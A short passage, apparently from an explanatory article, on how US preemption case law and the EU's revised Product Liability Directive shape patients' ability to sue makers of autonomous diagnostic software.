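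US law complicates the case for a higher standard. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed state-law claims over a device cleared through the 510(k) process. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it ruled that premarket approval shields a device's manufacturer from most such claims. If the FDA required premarket approval for autonomous software, patients would get stronger evidence before sale but could lose much of their ability to sue afterwards.

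The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which explicitly covers software, is due to make claims easier for patients injured by products sold from 9 December 2026. They will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. Courts may presume a defect if technical complexity makes one too hard to prove. A manufacturer that expects to pay for missed disease also has more reason to have experts regrade a sample of its software's negative results.
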